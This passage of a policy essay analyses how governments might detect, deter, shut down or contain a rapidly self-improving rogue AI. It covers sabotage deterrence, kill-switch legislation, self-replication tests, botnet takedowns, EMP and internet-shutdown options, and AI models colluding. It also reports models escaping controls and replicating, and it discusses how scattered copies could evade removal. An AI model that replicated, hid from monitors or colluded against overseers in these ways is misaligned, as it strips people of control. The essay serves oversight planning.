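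The better signs are inside the organisation, such as how long a round of improvement takes, how much computing power goes to experiments that no person designed, and whether researchers still understand the changes they approve. Outsiders could learn about these from an employee, an inspector or a spy. They might also notice that a company had stopped hiring researchers or had begun releasing much better models than they would expect from its computing power, though both have innocent explanations.

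Arnold raises three other problems. Progress may be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and it may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying may itself cause a crisis, because an agent who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal the rival's methods. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, since a state that appears to be behind is less likely to be sabotaged.

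A false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what is really a national cloud-computing service. If the United States misses a new architecture, it may not respond at all. Inspections are a difficult remedy, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart.

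Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause a war, but say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect recursive self-improvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They also hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections.

They are probably right that abandoning MAIM would not make rivals easier to observe. But a state still has to decide when to attack from what it can see. Abecassis finds the hope for inspections circular, because states would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but would need a credible threat to obtain inspections. He thinks they could escape this circle only by threatening something else the rival values, which would be closer to blackmail.

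METR could not determine how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, even with the company's cooperation. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement with less evidence, while the people it was assessing tried to mislead it.

### Where is the red line?

Wildeford and Delaney expect states to advance by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that none of them seems worth a war. Each training run is a little larger than the last, and AI does slightly more of the research. The other side never sees anything as unmistakable as a missile launch.

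Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation with full autonomy, but add that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Delaney gives a similar example from Europe, where nobody has specified what a Russian drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if intrusions always went unpunished.

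A vague threat can make a rival cautious, but these examples all involve acts that are obvious once they happen, such as a blackout or a drone over Poland. Even the staff may not notice when AI goes from doing most of the research to doing all of it. In 2026, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, while people at OpenAI were still supplying most of the ideas. An observer could have judged that point to be very close or some distance away, depending on whether they counted code or ideas.

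Abecassis also thinks the proposed line comes too late. Once AI can do all the research, an ordinary software project could become a bid for dominance, perhaps within days or weeks. He would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or at the concentration of enough computing power to develop frontier AI, which outsiders can monitor far more easily. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and preserve access to current, safe applications. This is a preventive approach, and it requires everyone to give up or delay the benefits of more advanced AI as well.

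### Would sabotage work, and would it start a war?

Even a state that recognises the danger may only be able to delay a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that the rival can rebuild destroyed data centres, move its training elsewhere, or spread it over many sites. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both kept advancing, though more slowly, and he had not seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and the results depend on what the players and organisers assume. Still, the exercises suggest that people who think about the problem find it hard to see how sabotage alone would stop a determined state.

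Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND give another reason to doubt the threat. A state that gives in loses its AI programme, and so does one that holds out and is attacked. If those are the only two outcomes, it might as well continue and hope the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which leaves less for research. If rivals make their most severe threats against projects that use the riskiest methods, developers have a reason to choose safer ones. And if a state hardens its projects and refuses all inspections, others will have clearer evidence of its intentions and can consider stronger measures.

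A delay might be enough for an outsider facing a single system in a few known buildings. The outsider could use six months to find copies, question the staff and negotiate a permanent halt. The tabletop results are more discouraging for a state that wants to hold back an entire country, because a second company can continue the work after the first stops.

The number of targets also affects the risk of war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attacker could easily hit Pell's three data centres with conventional weapons, but if the centres are in a nuclear-armed country, that country may not treat the attack as a small one. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger" balance, in which each side watches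 the other with near-paranoia and neither knows when the critical moment has come.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are mistaking self-defence for aggression, because the threat to others comes from the attempt to gain total dominance through superintelligence. They expect international norms to change as governments recognise the danger, and hope that talks and a known ladder of escalation will make miscalculation less likely. They argue that without such measures, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

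Hendrycks and Khoja use the American threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks as proof that vague red lines can deter. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy, set out in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason for China not to sabotage American AI. If vague threats work as well as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, they should deter the saboteur as well as the developer.

James Fearon, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, questions whether the fear behind MAIM is justified. He expects nuclear powers to remain vulnerable to one another after advanced AI arrives, because even a superintelligent planner could not properly rehearse a first strike that had to destroy every enemy warhead, and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements and systems cut off from outside networks. A nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AI would therefore be very hard to conquer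 or coerce. If governments believe this, they have less reason to attack a rival's data centres. But Fearon's argument concerns states that gain power over other states, so it is less reassuring about a system that no state controls.

The RAND critics would rather make attacks less attractive. Mazarr proposes formal mutual promises not to attack AI projects, along with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and measures to hide, disperse and harden AI infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. These measures might well make war between states less likely, but they would also protect a challenger. A system running in dispersed, hardened data centres is harder for a foreign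 enemy to destroy, and would be harder for anyone to stop if its own developers lost control of it.

### Is MAIM 25% likely?

Delaney puts a number on the chance that sabotage and threats would hold back a leading country. He assumes that the United States is ahead, and breaks the argument into three premises:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
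2. Given that, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying Delaney's probabilities for his three premises gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. He justifies multiplying them by treating the premises as largely independent, but they don't need to be. The probability that all three are true equals the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both. Delaney states his second and third premises in this conditional form, so the multiplication is valid as long as his figures are conditional too.

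That is harder than it sounds because, as he notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down if attacked, and that China can partly tell whether it would. China attacks with 80% probability if the United States would back down and 30% if it would not. The overall chance of an attack is still 60%. But because China is more likely to attack if the United States would back down, the chance that the United States backs down after an attack is now 80%, and the product rises to about 34%. The product would fall if an attack made the American public angrier and less willing to compromise.

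The definitions cause two further problems. Delaney counts the second premise as true only if attacks cause a delay of at least six months. One of his reasons for doubting the third is that attacks may fail to hold back American AI. If he lowered both figures for this reason, he counted part of the same risk twice. The 25% also leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the United States takes the threat seriously and never races. Deterrence would have worked, but the second premise would be false because there would be no attack.

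The result is also sensitive to small changes. Lowering each figure by ten percentage points reduces the product to 15%, and raising each by ten points increases it to about 39%. Delaney's list of premises is more useful than the total because it shows where people disagree, though the case of an outsider with a capability lead would need a different list.

### When the outsider is ahead

MAIM is mainly useful to the side that is behind, but Harrow, or its country's government, is ahead, and the system it wants to stop is catching up.

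A more capable AI could help the leader analyse intelligence, find weaknesses in Pell's networks and defend its own. Delaney notes that a country with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with its rivals' AI development. The advantage is greatest on the lower steps of the ladder. If the challenger's host country has nuclear weapons, Fearon's argument also applies to the leader, and better AI does not make it safe to bomb that country's data centres.

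The leader also thinks it has less reason to hurry. Suppose the harm from launching an attack is 10 on some scale, the harm from falling under a rival's control is 100, and an attack always works. A trailing state that is sure to lose if it does nothing should attack once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the danger is real. A leader facing the same danger might believe that its next model has an 80% chance of keeping it ahead without an attack. Its expected harm from waiting if the danger is real is then 20, so it should wait until it is more than 50% sure. Gathering that much evidence takes time, and the challenger keeps growing meanwhile. If the leader is wrong about its next model, it will have waited for more evidence than it needed.

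Other countries would also be more suspicious of the leader's motives than of a weaker state's. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI or to deny them to rivals. When the leader attacks, these two motives look the same from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja can describe a weaker state's sabotage as self-defence against a bid for dominance, but the strongest state's sabotage of the second strongest may look like part of such a bid.

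A leader would do better to argue that the challenger is out of control, since a rogue AI would threaten everyone, including the government of the country where it runs. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even a developer's allies would be gravely concerned about a loss of control. But the leader would need evidence that others could check, and providing it might mean revealing its spies or its own capabilities. Pell's government might also prefer to deal with the system on its own, which would be best for everyone if it could do so in time.

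The leader could make its case more convincing by restraining itself. Delaney thinks that a country would probably provoke escalation if it sabotaged its rival while racing ahead, and that agreeing to limit its own AI would make a settlement easier. But a mutual halt would leave the follower permanently in second place, so the leader might have to offer something in return, such as access to its models or a share of the economic benefits.

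### Emergency orders

A government with legal authority over the data centres doesn't need MAIM, since it can order the company to stop. In July 2026, US Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to create this power, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures. According to DW, the company itself would disable or slow down the relevant processes, without a physical switch.

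The bill handles urgency fairly well, because a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order while it waited. Officials would then check compliance through audits, monitoring data or inspections. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A month of defiance could therefore cost $600 million, more than the yearly revenue at which the bill begins to apply, but a company that expected to dominate the world economy might still think that worth paying. Officials would also be asked to consider gradual measures, such as reducing a model's computing power or moving its users to an earlier version, and to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure.

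The bill fits a self-improving system less well. It covers companies that offer their technology to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. If Pell uses its newest system only internally, the bill may not apply, although officials could widen the definitions by rule. The emergency power also depends on an incident. Incidents include interference with a shutdown, hiding from monitors, at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage, and pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. A system that improves itself ten times faster than before, as its developer hoped, does not clearly meet any of these conditions.

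The bill would also require a company that receives a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights. Investigators would need them, and the company might need them to restore the system after a false alarm. But the order would leave behind a complete copy of the dangerous model, which someone would have to guard.

Other American measures in 2026 were voluntary or still proposals. An executive order of June 2 asked companies to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Office of Ted Lieu. The government might still not learn of a model that a company used for months and never released. In a July letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, which reports the letter, recommends that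 the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive work on preventing loss of control but very little on how to respond to it, and proposes a framework that covers containment, neutralising the threat and making society more resilient. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist. An official with the power to order a shutdown would therefore have no agreed measurement to base the order on.

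### Reporting deadlines and the time available

Developers will often be the first to know that something has gone wrong, so reporting deadlines matter. California's SB 53 generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 1, 2027. The Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days.

The table compares these deadlines with the leads calculated earlier, for an outsider whose capability doubles every six months and a challenger that starts doubling every month. The comparison assumes the developer recognises the problem on the first day.

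| Outsider's lead at the start | Days until the challenger catches up | Days left after a 72-hour report | Days left after a 15-day report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 73 | 70 | 58 |
| Seven months | 43 | 40 | 28 |
| Four months | 24 | 21 | 9 |

Either deadline is tolerable with a one-year lead. With a four-month lead, the 15-day deadline uses up most of the available time. That deadline could be much too long late in a race. In the earlier example of growth with *p* = 2, an outsider still twice as capable as the challenger had only about a week left, so a report due in 15 days would arrive about a week too late.

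The time a developer takes to notice the problem could matter more than the reporting deadline. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their controls and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Ted Lieu, they roamed the internet unchecked for four days. That is longer than New York's reporting period. If a developer took three weeks to recognise that its system was improving dangerously fast, a four-month lead would be gone by the time even a 72-hour report arrived. Both states' deadlines apply to safety incidents, and managers pleased with the speed of their research may not think they have had one.

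Suppose the developer takes three weeks to notice and another 72 hours to report, and officials then need a week to establish who controls the system, two weeks to agree on an order, and a week to carry it out and check that the machines are off. They would finish with 21 days to spare if the lead is one year, but nine days too late if it is seven months. They could save most of the two weeks by agreeing in advance on what evidence justifies a temporary shutdown. A power cut of a few days should require much less evidence than a missile strike because it is easy to reverse.

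## Could it be removed after it has copied itself across the internet?

So far, Pell's system has run in only three buildings. Suppose that while officials spend two weeks agreeing on an order, the system copies its weights to rented servers in a dozen countries and to some machines it has hacked. The power cut then stops every copy in Pell's data centres, but the others keep running.

Removing most of the system helps much less once it has copied itself across the internet. If officials switch off 94% of the machines at a known site, they remove most of its computing power and know where the rest is. But if they delete 94% of its scattered copies, they don't know where the other 6% are, and those can replace the deleted ones. Even a very good search is likely to miss some. If there are 1,000 copies and searchers have a 99% chance of finding each one, they will miss about ten.

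An outsider may be able to contain a system that it cannot remove. Containment limits what the copies can do, for instance by keeping them from spreading or from reaching a power station's controls, while removal leaves no working copy anywhere. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. Responders should contain and then neutralise the AI in the costly cases, but where control cannot be regained, society can only reduce what the AI is able to attack. Containment has to continue for as long as any copy survives, and a self-improving system may get better at breaking out.

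Whether defenders can keep up depends on how fast the system copies itself and how long each copy survives. Suppose each copy makes one new copy a day. If defenders delete copies after half a day on average, 1,000 copies shrink to one in about a week. If they take two days on average, the number of copies doubles about every 33 hours. But if one new copy in a hundred lands on a machine that nobody ever checks, the number of copies eventually starts doubling about every five weeks, even if defenders delete all the others after half a day on average.

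### Can AI models copy themselves yet?

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five frontier models on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks developed at the UK's AI Security Institute. The tasks cover the main things a model would need to do to replicate: obtain money or computing power, get its weights out of its developer's systems, install itself on new machines, and stay there for a long time. The models succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly, but they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

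By May 2026, some models could do several of these steps in sequence. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the nonprofit Palisade Research told models to break into other computers on a test network and set up working copies of themselves there, and some succeeded. The paper did not test whether a model would try this without being told to.

The test network was also an easy target. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly pointed out that the researchers had planted the flaws the models exploited. He thought even moderate monitoring in a real company would make the results look much less frightening. A large model is hard to move without being noticed, because it might have to send 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it took over a new machine.

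Smaller models avoid much of this problem. On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could spread among cheap, poorly secured household devices. The models could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security barriers. Anthropic projected that small models would be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. The company also said that no fully autonomous rogue replicator existed yet, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

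Experts disagreed about how worried to be. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried about a worm that could improvise ways into unfamiliar devices.

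None of these tests shows a model surviving for long against people trying to remove it. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It compares RepliBench with a study that found weak signs of the ability, and notes that neither showed sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources while avoiding detection. That gap had narrowed by late 2026, but persistence is still the least tested part of autonomous replication.

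A system like Pell's would have to trade capability for places to hide. Its full weights would probably need data-centre chips, which can be rented or stolen in relatively few places. The chips' owners keep records and can check their machines if a government asks. A much smaller version could hide in far more places, but it would be less capable and have little computing power for research. The outsider might then remove the dangerous system but leave a weaker one that could grow back. Anthropic warned that small replicators might find ways to reach data-centre processors. It also thinks a realistic worst case would involve a swarm of different models on different kinds of hardware, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. Defenders who learned to recognise one kind of copy could still miss the others.

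### TrickBot and Emotet

Police and companies already have experience fighting software that spreads. A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, usually through a smaller number of command servers. TrickBot and Emotet were two of the largest in 2020, and criminals used both to deliver ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Microsoft and its partners attacked TrickBot in October 2020, shortly before the American elections. According to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020), they identified 69 core servers and quickly disabled 62. The operators tried to bring 59 replacements online, and the partners disabled all but one. By October 18, they had taken down 120 of 128 servers, or 94%. Microsoft had to return to court for further orders as new servers appeared, but in some cases it identified a new server, found its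 hosting company, worked out the legal basis for acting and had the server disabled in less than three hours.

TrickBot survived the takedown. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims in the eleven months that followed. TrickBot was the most prevalent malware family by May 2021, about seven months after losing nearly all its core servers. The security company Intel 471 had judged that a significant disruption would probably require cleaning infected computers on a large scale, as well as acting against the servers and the people who ran them. It expected the operators to rebuild the botnet with little trouble even if someone cleaned every infected machine.

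The operation against Emotet in January 2021 went further. Authorities in eight countries took control of its infrastructure from the inside and redirected victims' machines to police-controlled servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). *Operation Reacharound* (Paganini, 2021) puts the number of captured servers at 700 or more. Investigators also replaced the malware on captured servers with a file of their own, so that infected computers would download it in their next scheduled Emotet update, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators. About 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected over the previous nine and a half months.

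Emotet stayed down for ten months, while TrickBot's operators had begun replacing servers within days. The main reason is probably that the police cut off Emotet's infected computers as well as taking its servers, so the gang could not reconnect to those computers from somewhere else. But the police file did not remove any other malware from the computers, and the gang was still free to rebuild. In November 2021, TrickBot, which had survived the attempt to remove it, helped bring Emotet back by installing it on machines that TrickBot had already infected, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*.

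### Where the comparison fails

A botnet's infected computers mostly run commands sent from other servers, so the police can disable the network by seizing those servers. A copy of an AI that has its own weights can keep working after losing contact with all the others. Arresting the operators wouldn't help either, because each copy can make its own decisions. The outsider would have a better chance against a program that used stolen access to a company's model, because the company could cancel the access and every copy would stop working.

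Time also matters more against a system that improves itself. A criminal gang probably doesn't become much more capable during the ten months it takes to rebuild a botnet. An AI whose capability doubled every month would be about a thousand times as capable by then, although scattered copies with little computing power would probably improve far more slowly. Criminals also have to attack people to make money, which gives defenders something to look for, while an AI that only needed to survive could avoid conspicuous activity until the search ended.

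The outsider has some advantages over the police who fought Emotet. A capable model is much larger than malware, so it takes longer to copy and needs better hardware to run. Attacking through the update system might also work again, because copies that improve together have to exchange new code or weights. An outsider that got into this exchange could send them something that switched them off. The AI could protect itself by using digital signatures to prove where an upgrade came from. The outsider would then have to steal the signing key or capture a copy that held it.

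Copies that accepted no upgrades from one another would be safe from this attack, but each could use only its own computing power for research. In the growth model, splitting a system into 100 equal, isolated parts slows software progress in each part tenfold if λ is 0.5. The system therefore has to improve more slowly to become harder to remove.

### Electromagnetic pulse

If a search failed, a government might consider measures that affect every machine in a region, including those without a copy of the AI. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States could conceivably use alone, at short notice and with global reach. Vermeer assumes that the AI is spreading worldwide, or likely to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. Two of the options attack the infrastructure an AI depends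 on. The third, sending other AI programs after it, is more targeted but still speculative.

In the most destructive option, the United States would detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground to produce an electromagnetic pulse. The part of the pulse most likely to damage electronics is very brief and induces high voltages in electrical conductors. Its field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and perhaps destroy small components connected to it.

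A single pulse can cover more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half of the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea, gets more than 75% of it. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Larger warheads would not help much, because the peak field stops rising above a certain explosive yield. The detonations would also have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover, and nobody knows how long that takes. Surviving copies could use the gaps to move or prepare.

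A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field inside it tenfold, which would reduce the 500 volts in Vermeer's example to 50. Large computing facilities may be built similarly. Many modern electronics also have some protection against static electricity, which would help against the pulse. Vermeer thinks the effect on computers is probably unknowable without an actual detonation.

Long cables pick up more of an electromagnetic pulse than short ones, so power lines may be more vulnerable than the servers a government wants to destroy. Damaging the grid could still stop an AI by cutting off its electricity, but people would also lose power, along with communications and computers they might need to fight whatever survived. The attack makes sense only if it hurts the AI more than it hurts the people resisting it, and an AI with shielded machines or stored backups might recover first.

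Other countries could also mistake the attack for a pre-emptive nuclear strike, since American warheads would be disabling their infrastructure, unless Washington had warned them and they believed the warning. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option. A government that knows where the copies are can cut the power to those buildings with far less risk, while one that doesn't has to cover so much territory that the number of warheads and the damage become enormous.

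### Shutting down the internet

Disconnecting the internet would be less destructive than a nuclear pulse, though hospitals, banks, traffic systems and armed forces rely on it. The aim would be to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do this, which could be used together.

One option is to disrupt the domain name system, which translates website names that people can easily remember into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government might be able to act quickly with its allies. But those operators run nearly 2,000 copies of the servers around the world. Many other computers also store recent answers, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. Even after that, an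 AI might be barely affected, because it could store the numerical addresses it needed.

Another method is to disrupt internet routing. Networks constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and the largest providers carry traffic between the others. If all the largest providers withdrew their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. The United States would need to control nearly all of these providers, and most are probably based abroad. Automatic systems might also detect the change and reverse it, and a capable AI could try to set up its own routes through smaller networks.

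Governments could also cut physical connections. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 exchange points, and undersea cables carry nearly all traffic between continents. More than 600 of these cables have been built or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. The rest could travel over satellites, lines within countries and private connections between large companies. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible to carry out quickly enough to be useful.

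Even a perfect shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. A disconnected copy still has its weights, so it can keep running and start spreading again when the connection returns. Defenders would have to check machines before reconnecting them, and organise that work without the internet, so a shutdown would slow both the copying and the search for copies. It would help most if defenders already had a way to recognise infected machines and another way to communicate.

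### The Robot Insurgency exercise

All of these measures assume that officials know they are dealing with an AI. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, about a global cyberattack by rogue agents, tested what officials might do before they knew. Smith and colleagues ran it in two-hour sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with about 50 participants in all. About a third were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts.

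In the first turn, someone has attacked vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening in other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have established that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

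Attribution mattered so much because the possible culprits called for conflicting policies towards China. Players regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks.

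The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to shut down only those. In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Players disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves, since civilians might also destroy equipment needed for recovery.

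The players were pessimistic about fighting a rogue AI largely because the scenario's designers had already let the agents spread around the world before the second turn. The exercise is more informative about the preceding week, when action could have done more good but the players' main options depended on a question they could not answer. All four groups wanted a channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI before a crisis began. One group also pointed out that the agents might have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need a separate way to talk.

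RAND's 2025 study of emergency preparedness helps explain why the warning might come so late. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection relies mainly on developers' own monitoring and pre-release tests, with little independent checking, and models may behave differently in tests than in real use. Open models are even harder to monitor because people can modify them with little oversight. The researchers consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. They recommend that governments agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control and track computing resources, and that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and rehearse their procedures for raising the alarm.

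Governments have since begun to practise for AI-related crises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to such a crisis. In Pell's case, this practice would help most if it settled in advance who could order hosting companies in a dozen countries to search their machines. Microsoft was able to disable TrickBot's new servers within hours partly because it had studied the network for years and already knew whom to call.

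## Does stopping one advanced AI take another, and could that one be trusted?

Hosting companies in a dozen countries would take a long time to search their machines for copies of Pell's model. Harrow could offer to search faster with its own best model, which is still more capable than Pell's and can examine thousands of machines at once. Officials who accepted would have to trust one powerful AI to get rid of another.

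### Why a second superintelligence might be necessary

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has considered whether people would have any other choice. His essays deal with superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems that are vastly better than people at every intellectual task and that make and carry out their own plans. The most pessimistic hypothesis is that only one such agent can keep another from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The argument has five steps:

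1. A superintelligent agent can find ways to gain power that people could not think of in advance, or would not recognise until too late.
2. Blocking them therefore takes work of superhuman quality.
3. Only another superintelligent agent can do that work.
4. The two agents together could overpower humanity, even if each can hold the other back.
5. People are therefore safe only while the agents cannot or will not cooperate against them.

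Carlsmith finds the first two steps very plausible. His best guess is that even the weakest superintelligent system could easily break out of today's best containment.

Carlsmith has several reasons to doubt the third step. By the time the first superintelligence arrives, slightly weaker AIs will already have changed the world. Its developer may have used those AIs to strengthen security, and rival companies will have strong systems too. He also thinks it's unclear how much of an advantage one superintelligence has over many fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than people. And some of the work, such as looking for back doors in code, doesn't need an agent with long-term goals.

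These reasons are strongest when progress is slow. When capability doubles every month, an AI four months behind has only about 6% of the leader's capability and would need a great many copies to make up the difference. Carlsmith himself finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage after a very fast takeoff.

Another of his essays, *AI for AI safety*, describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet able to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. An outsider could look for a helper AI in that range. Harrow might send an older model after Pell's copies and keep its newest one locked up. But the older model has to be good enough to win, and Pell's system is catching up with it. *AI for AI safety* also expresses doubt that anyone will be able to benefit from the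 sweet spot for long.

### Would the two cooperate?

Two AIs would not automatically side with each other. Carlsmith points out that they would need a way to communicate, or would have to predict each other well enough to coordinate without communicating. They would also need a reason to cooperate, which they would have from the start if they shared a long-term goal. Otherwise, they would have to agree on how to divide whatever they won, and Harrow's AI might get a better deal from people.

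Whether the second AI can be trusted therefore depends heavily on how similar it is to the first. Copies of one model are likely to share any fault in their goals, while models from companies that use different training methods are less likely to. Suppose Harrow thinks its AI has a 10% chance of turning against people. By the time Harrow needs it, Pell's AI has already turned against people, which is evidence that Harrow's might too. If half of all such failures come from something both companies do, such as using a common training method, the chance that Harrow's AI has the same fault or one of its own rises to about 55%. If Pell built its AI from weights stolen from Harrow, the chance could be higher still.

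The second AI could also cause a disaster without conspiring with the first. In one of Carlsmith's examples, company A's best model goes rogue, people ask company B's model to help stop it, and company B's model then goes rogue on its own. Keeping the two models from communicating would not prevent this.

An outsider could try to reward AIs for loyalty. Carlsmith discusses rewarding AIs that cooperate, for example by reporting another AI's misbehaviour with evidence that people can check. The AI would have to believe the offer, but people have already made false offers to AIs in experiments. A rogue AI could also offer more, which would start a bidding war. Rewards work best with weaker systems, because an AI that can easily take control can also take whatever people were going to give it.

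He is much more wary of threats, partly on moral grounds and partly because they commit powerful agents to making things worse for one another. So even if threats could deter a rogue AI the way MAIM is meant to deter governments, he would not recommend trying them.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

In a RAND paper, Vermeer describes two kinds of program that a government might release against a rogue AI that had already spread. Both would be narrow tools with little or no freedom to set their own goals. Nobody has built either kind, but he thinks they are more likely to work than the paper's other options, which include pulse weapons and internet shutdowns.

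"Digital vermin", an idea credited to Edward Geist of RAND, are programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power. They would break into the same machines, copy themselves and fill the processors with useless calculations. Criminals already do something similar with programs that secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. To keep up with an AI that was trying to delete them, the vermin would have to modify themselves and adapt to new kinds of machine.

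Vermin would have to take nearly all of the rogue AI's computing power to slow its research much. In Jones's model with λ at 0.5, taking half of it slows software progress to 71% of its original speed, and taking 90% slows it to 32%. Vermin would do more damage to activities that depend on how many copies the AI can run at once. But the AI's weights would stay on the disk, and the owners of the machines would also lose computing power.

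Ideally the vermin would have a built-in kill switch, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it, and because a government facing catastrophe might not care about cleaning up afterwards. Without the switch, the government would have released a self-modifying program that spreads by breaking into computers and can't be recalled. That is uncomfortably close to the original problem, even if the vermin are much less intelligent than the AI they compete with.

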